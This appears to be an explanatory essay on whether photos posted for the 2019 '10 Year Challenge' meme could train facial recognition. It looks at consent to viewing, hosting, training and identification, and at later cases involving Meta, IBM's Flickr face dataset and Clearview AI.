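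The same technology led to two large settlements. In 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook users in Illinois, according to ABC News' *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit*. Texas reached its own settlement in July 2024. Its Attorney General, Ken Paxton, had sued in 2022 under a state law that requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing their face geometry. He alleged that the company had turned on Tag Suggestions for all Texans without explaining it, and had run the software on "virtually every face" in photos uploaded to Facebook. That would include the faces of people without accounts, who had no setting to turn it off. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. It must also notify Texas of activities that may fall under the state's biometric laws, and The Texas Tribune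 (2024) reported that the two sides then have 60 days to try to resolve any objection.

These cases concern consent to face templates and are not evidence that Facebook trained software on the meme. They do show that Facebook's reminder about its facial recognition setting was a poor answer to O'Neill's concern about training. The setting determined whether Facebook kept a template of a person's face, but neither the company's announcements nor the FTC's description indicates that turning it off kept that person's photos out of a training set.

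### Facial recognition at Meta since then

The difference between templates and training mattered again in November 2021, when Meta shut down Face Recognition. Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, announced that the company would delete more than a billion templates. He wrote that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had "opted in", though that term overstates the choice made by people who had never changed the original default. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021) quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who pointed out that the company was keeping the DeepFace model. Deleting a person's template stops the system from looking them up but does not undo whatever the model learned from their photos.

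Pesenti described the shutdown as a move away from broad identification towards narrower uses, such as helping people back into locked accounts. Meta began testing such uses in October 2024. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) explains that if the company suspects an advertisement of misusing a celebrity's image, its software compares the face in the advertisement with the celebrity's profile pictures. People locked out of their accounts can send a video selfie for comparison with their own photos. Meta extended both measures to Britain and the European Union in March 2025, and to South Korea during that year. By September 2025 the celebrity system covered nearly 500,000 public figures. The company says it deletes the facial data after each comparison.

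The selfie check gives Meta a direct interest in recognizing people as they age. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* states that the software may compare the selfie with any previous profile photo on Facebook, and some of a long-standing user's photos will be more than ten years old. This weakens the idea that pictures of the same people years apart were of no use to the company, though it is no reason to think that Meta used the 2019 photos.

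In 2026 Meta came close to reviving the broad identification it had given up. In February, MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the company planned to let wearers of its smart glasses identify people they looked at. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a campaign group, asked the FTC and state authorities to stop the plan. In June, Wired found code for the feature in the glasses' companion app. According to Horne's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026), Meta said it was only exploring the technology, but core components had been in the app since as early as January. The feature did not appear to be active.

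Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported that the code was on 50 million phones. Meta removed it within days, and Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credited public pressure. Narayanan had assured users in 2019 that Facebook's technology "still does not recognize you to strangers", and Pesenti had promised in 2021 that the company would be public about how it intended to use any future version. The public instead learned of the plan from an internal document and of the code from reporters.

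*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position on smart glasses, citing facial recognition among the risks. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, agreed that the devices need safeguards but said she was confident in the existing rules.

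## What people consented to when they posted their photos

Posting a photo can permit several different uses of it, and someone who agrees to one has not necessarily agreed to the others. This is a problem for an obvious reply to O'Neill, that people joined the 10 Year Challenge voluntarily and so accepted the consequences when they posted.

### Four kinds of permission

The dispute over the meme involved four of these:

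- Viewing: other people may look at the photo.
- Hosting: the platform may store the photo and show it to them.
- Training: someone may use the photo as an example from which software learns.
- Identification: software may use the photo to work out who a person is.

Suppose a woman posts a party photo from 2009 beside a selfie from 2019 on a public Instagram account, using the meme's hashtag. She has clearly allowed strangers to see the photos, because hashtags help strangers find posts. She has also allowed Instagram to host them, since the post could not appear otherwise and she accepted terms of service that let the company copy and display what she uploads.

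It is much less clear that she has permitted training. The platform might point to broad wording in its terms, but another company that copies the post has no agreement with her. Training would be a secondary use of her photos, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one she shared them for.

Identification is a separate matter from training. Software trained on her photos learns a little from her face and is then used mostly on other people. Identification software is used to recognise her, and it could do so from a single picture even if it had been trained entirely on strangers. Facebook let users refuse identification, at least on paper, through its face-tagging setting.

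Her friends may also be in the party photo, and she cannot give permission for them. If she first uploaded it in 2009, she could not have taken face tagging into account, because Facebook introduced it a year later.

### O'Neill's remedies

In 2019 O'Neill wanted both users and companies to change. "We have to be responsible for safeguarding our own data," she told Marketplace. In her follow-up, she suggested that people think of their data as money and not spend it foolishly, though she was not fond of the comparison. She said she checked her settings and old posts on one platform each week and did a fuller audit once a year. She also advised people to turn off Facebook's face tagging. She thought people should pause before joining a game like the 10 Year Challenge and consider what the data could do more than who might be collecting it.

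She did not expect this to be enough. KQED's *How Your 10-Year Challenge Photos Could Be Used Against You*, which reported her NPR interview, described her call for new regulation to hold companies accountable for how they use data. In the follow-up she pointed to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which Google had just been fined €50 million for not telling people clearly what it collected. She compared the problem to climate change, where industry has to make the largest cuts but people should still recycle their bottles. Writing about genetic tests, she said companies should keep to "the uses we agreed to". Applied to photos, that principle would stop a company from treating permission to host them as permission to train on them.

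O'Neill's example of what could go wrong was Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It obtained data that a personality quiz on Facebook had collected about the people who took it and their friends. KQED put the number of users affected at up to 87 million. The case showed that something people treat as a game can supply data for a purpose they never considered.

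The Cambridge Analytica quiz collected data differently from the meme. The quiz was an app with access to people's accounts, while the meme involved no app, and participants mostly exposed only their own pictures. The comparison also weakens O'Neill's advice to individuals and better supports regulation, because most of the 87 million people affected had never taken the quiz, so being careful about quizzes would not have protected them.

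### Whether caution can work

People can only guard against uses they can imagine. O'Neill partly conceded this when she told NPR that "we may not have the sophistication to recognize the pattern now", though she thought people should learn to. But even a sophisticated user in 2009 would have struggled to foresee what companies would do with faces ten years later.

Caution gives people some control over who sees a photo. If the woman in the example had shared her post only with friends, a stranger searching the hashtag would not have found it. But she would have had to restrict the post before anyone copied it, and she would have lost the wide audience that made the meme fun. The objection holds against caution as the main remedy, although O'Neill never offered it as the only one.

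Others think that people who publish a photo give up any claim to control it. Many researchers used to work on roughly this assumption. David Shamma, who helped assemble a large collection of Flickr photos at Yahoo, recalled the attitude as "No harm, no foul" in CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*, a 2019 CNN report.

The argument holds for viewing, since someone who posts publicly cannot reasonably complain that a stranger looked. But a stranger who saw the woman in a café in 2009 could not normally have learned her name from her face, and face search makes that possible. Her decision to let people see her photo is little evidence of whether she would accept being identified in the café. The argument also assumes that the people in a photo chose to publish it, which may not be true of her friends at the party.

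*Consent, Appropriation by Manipulation, and the 10-Year Challenge*, a law review article, raises the possibility that technology companies manipulate people into disclosing private information. If a company had planted the meme to collect faces, the participants' consent would be doubtful whatever the terms of service said. Since there is no evidence that any company did, the stronger complaint is that people lacked the information to decide whether to let their photos be used to train facial recognition systems or to identify them.

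### IBM's dataset of Flickr faces

In January 2019, the same month the 10 Year Challenge spread, IBM released a collection of nearly a million annotated faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It attracted little public attention until NBC News reported on it in March.

Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) built the *Diversity in Faces* dataset from the collection Shamma had worked on, a public list of 100 million Flickr photos. For each photo, they checked that the link still worked and that the photo had a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a work on stated conditions. They then downloaded the photo, ran a face detector, and discarded faces that were too small or turned too far from the camera. For the remaining faces, they recorded measurements such as the distances between features, together with skin colour and estimated age and gender. They aimed to help researchers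 make facial recognition work equally well for everyone.

NBC called the photos "scraped", meaning copied automatically and in bulk from the web. HealthBlawg's *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019) objected that they "were licensed". The correction is fair, but the photographers granted the licences. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) pointed out that the people in the pictures had not consented to anything.

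One of the photos showed a couple eating ice cream with their two toddlers. Jessamyn West, a Vermont librarian and friend of the family, took it and put it on Flickr in 2013 under a Creative Commons licence. She told CNN that she would have felt differently if someone had asked her first. The family had even less say. Greg Peverill-Conti, who took more than 700 of the photos, said in ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent* that none of the people in them knew their images were being used this way. In *IBM Diversity in Faces*, Harvey (2021) found that "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" were among the ten most common tags in a sample of the collection. He also found that IBM had not credited the photographers, although many of the licences required it.

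IBM said that it took privacy seriously, limited access to verified researchers, and let people opt out. To opt out, people had to find out that they were in the collection and then email the company. Price (2019) noted in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* that IBM had not published the photographers' usernames, which made it difficult to find out who was in the collection. West found her pictures with a search tool that NBC had built.

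Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences, declined to defend or condemn IBM. Its *Use and Fair Use* argued that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" and that the remedy lay in public policy. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told CNN that companies should get explicit consent from the people whose faces they use, even when this is hard. Nvidia researchers had trained an image generator on 70,000 Flickr photos, and the company's David Luebke thought that many people either would not mind or would want to be included. Nvidia let those who objected opt out, for instance by adding the tag "no_cv" to a photo, but someone who had never heard of computer vision research was unlikely to do so.

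The lawsuits that followed did not decide whether publishing a photo amounts to consent. In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a smaller firm under the state's biometric privacy law. According to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*, the parties agreed to end the case against IBM, and judges ruled for Microsoft, Amazon and Google before trial, largely because too little of the relevant conduct had happened in Illinois. The judges also found that Microsoft and Amazon had not used IBM's collection to train or improve their facial recognition. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) reports that Google nevertheless settled litigation over the same collection on unspecified terms.

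IBM prepared people's photos for facial recognition research without asking the people in them. Its collection contained no names, so the case is not evidence about identification. The collection also did not link different photos of the same person, so it could not have shown how anyone had aged.

### Clearview AI and face search

Clearview AI, an American company, scraped photos from the web and social media without asking the people in them. It put the photos in a database that its customers, mainly police forces and government agencies, could use to identify people. A customer submits a photo of an unknown person, and the software searches the database for the same face.

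A database that contained the woman's 10 Year Challenge post would hold photos of her from 2009 and 2019. Someone with only an old photo of her could match it to the 2009 picture and find the 2019 one beside it. The software would not have to learn how faces age. O'Neill did not discuss this use of the photos.

Regulators have acted against scraping photos for facial recognition, even when the photos were public. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice.

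Clearview appealed against the British decision and at first won. The first tribunal ruled that the company fell outside the scope of British data protection law, according to the Information Commissioner's Office statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed, holding that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of British residents and that serving foreign police and governments did not exempt the company.

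Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reported that the company argued its technology does not monitor behaviour and warned that an order to delete data could end its business. If Clearview loses, a tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified. More than four years after the penalty, the dispute is largely about whether the Commissioner had the power to impose it.

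Americans who sued have not done much better. Their proposed settlement would have given them a stake in Clearview, so they would have gained if the company that took their photos did well. A federal appeals court rejected it in July 2026. The judges thought a deal with such "meager" benefits needed the agreement of someone representing people across the country, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

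O'Neill wanted rules that hold companies to account. Europe already had such rules when Clearview built its database. They have led to large fines, but the people in the photos still had to rely on regulators to discover the database and act against a company based abroad.

### Meta's use of public posts

Meta trains generative AI, software that produces text and images, on the public photos, captions and posts of adult users. It does this by default, without first asking each person to agree, so it treats people who have never heard of the policy the same as people who approve of it. *How to stop Meta tracking you through Instagram*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, includes instructions for opting out.

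Meta began this training in the European Union in May 2025, after notifying users and giving them a form to object. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused an emergency injunction that month, accepting that Meta could rely on its "legitimate interest" in training AI. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data without consent on this ground, as long as the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. The judges gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

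If that reasoning is right, European users' consent to training is not legally required, and their practical protection is the chance to refuse. That helps people who follow privacy news, but does little for someone who appears in another person's public photo and has no account through which to object.

A 10 Year Challenge post from 2019 that was still public would presumably fall within Meta's policy, though the person who posted it could not have known about the policy at the time. People who joined the trend of posting 2016 photos in January 2026 could at least have found out about it.

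Meta faced an outcry in July 2026 over Muse Image, an image generator with a feature that let people mention any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a new picture. Account holders were included unless they opted out, and they were not told when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The campaign group Public Citizen called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, which did not address the complaint that it had not asked account holders first.

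Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after the launch. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content in this way, but that the feature had "missed the mark". Meta kept the image generator, which can still work from photos that users supply, so someone who has saved another person's picture can presumably still upload it. The withdrawal did not change Meta's policy on training.

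Muse Image does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of permission. Meta described the photos as references for new pictures, which is neither training nor identification. In 2019, few people posting a selfie would have thought to refuse permission for strangers to generate pictures of them. It is difficult for individuals to foresee how their photos might be used, and any list of permissions written today will probably be incomplete too.

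### "Performance theater"

O'Neill returned to the subject in 2026, when people were uploading their photos to ChatGPT and sharing the caricatures it made. She wrote that "consent becomes performance theater" when participation becomes a game and its consequences are opaque. She argued that most participants do not know where their images end up, what else the images might be used for, which governments can access them, or how to withdraw consent later.

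The word "consented" fits the chatbot caricatures better than the 10 Year Challenge. Someone who uploads a photo to a chatbot has at least accepted an AI company's terms, even if they paid little attention to them. In 2019, nobody asked the challenge's participants, even as a formality, whether their photos could be used to train facial recognition.

She also pointed out that the risks are unequal, because surveillance falls more heavily on groups such as activists and immigrants. Getting consent from everyone in a training set would not remove these risks, because the police could still use the finished software on people who had not consented.

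O'Neill wrote that in 2019 people could still be unsure whether they were training companies' algorithms, but "In 2026, we know the answer is yes." That is true of posted photos in general, but Facebook's DeepFace and the MegaFace collection of Flickr faces show that it was already true in 2019.

Her answer does not apply to the meme's own photos. IBM's collection came from a list published in 2014, so it cannot have included them. Clearview may have copied some, but the British case concerns a searchable database, not a model of ageing. Muse Image used photos as references. If the meme's photos did reach a training set, the most plausible route is Meta's training on public posts. An image generator might learn something about ageing from pairs captioned "2009" and "2019", but nobody has shown that one did.

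O'Neill's new post also makes the broader claim that viral challenges "are never just about the immediate output" and are about building datasets. In 2019 she allowed that the meme might be innocuous, and later cases give little reason to abandon that view. IBM, Clearview and Meta did not need a viral challenge because they could use the photos people post every day. Someone who ignored every meme but kept a public Instagram account would still have been exposed to Clearview's scraping, Meta's training and, for three days, Muse Image.
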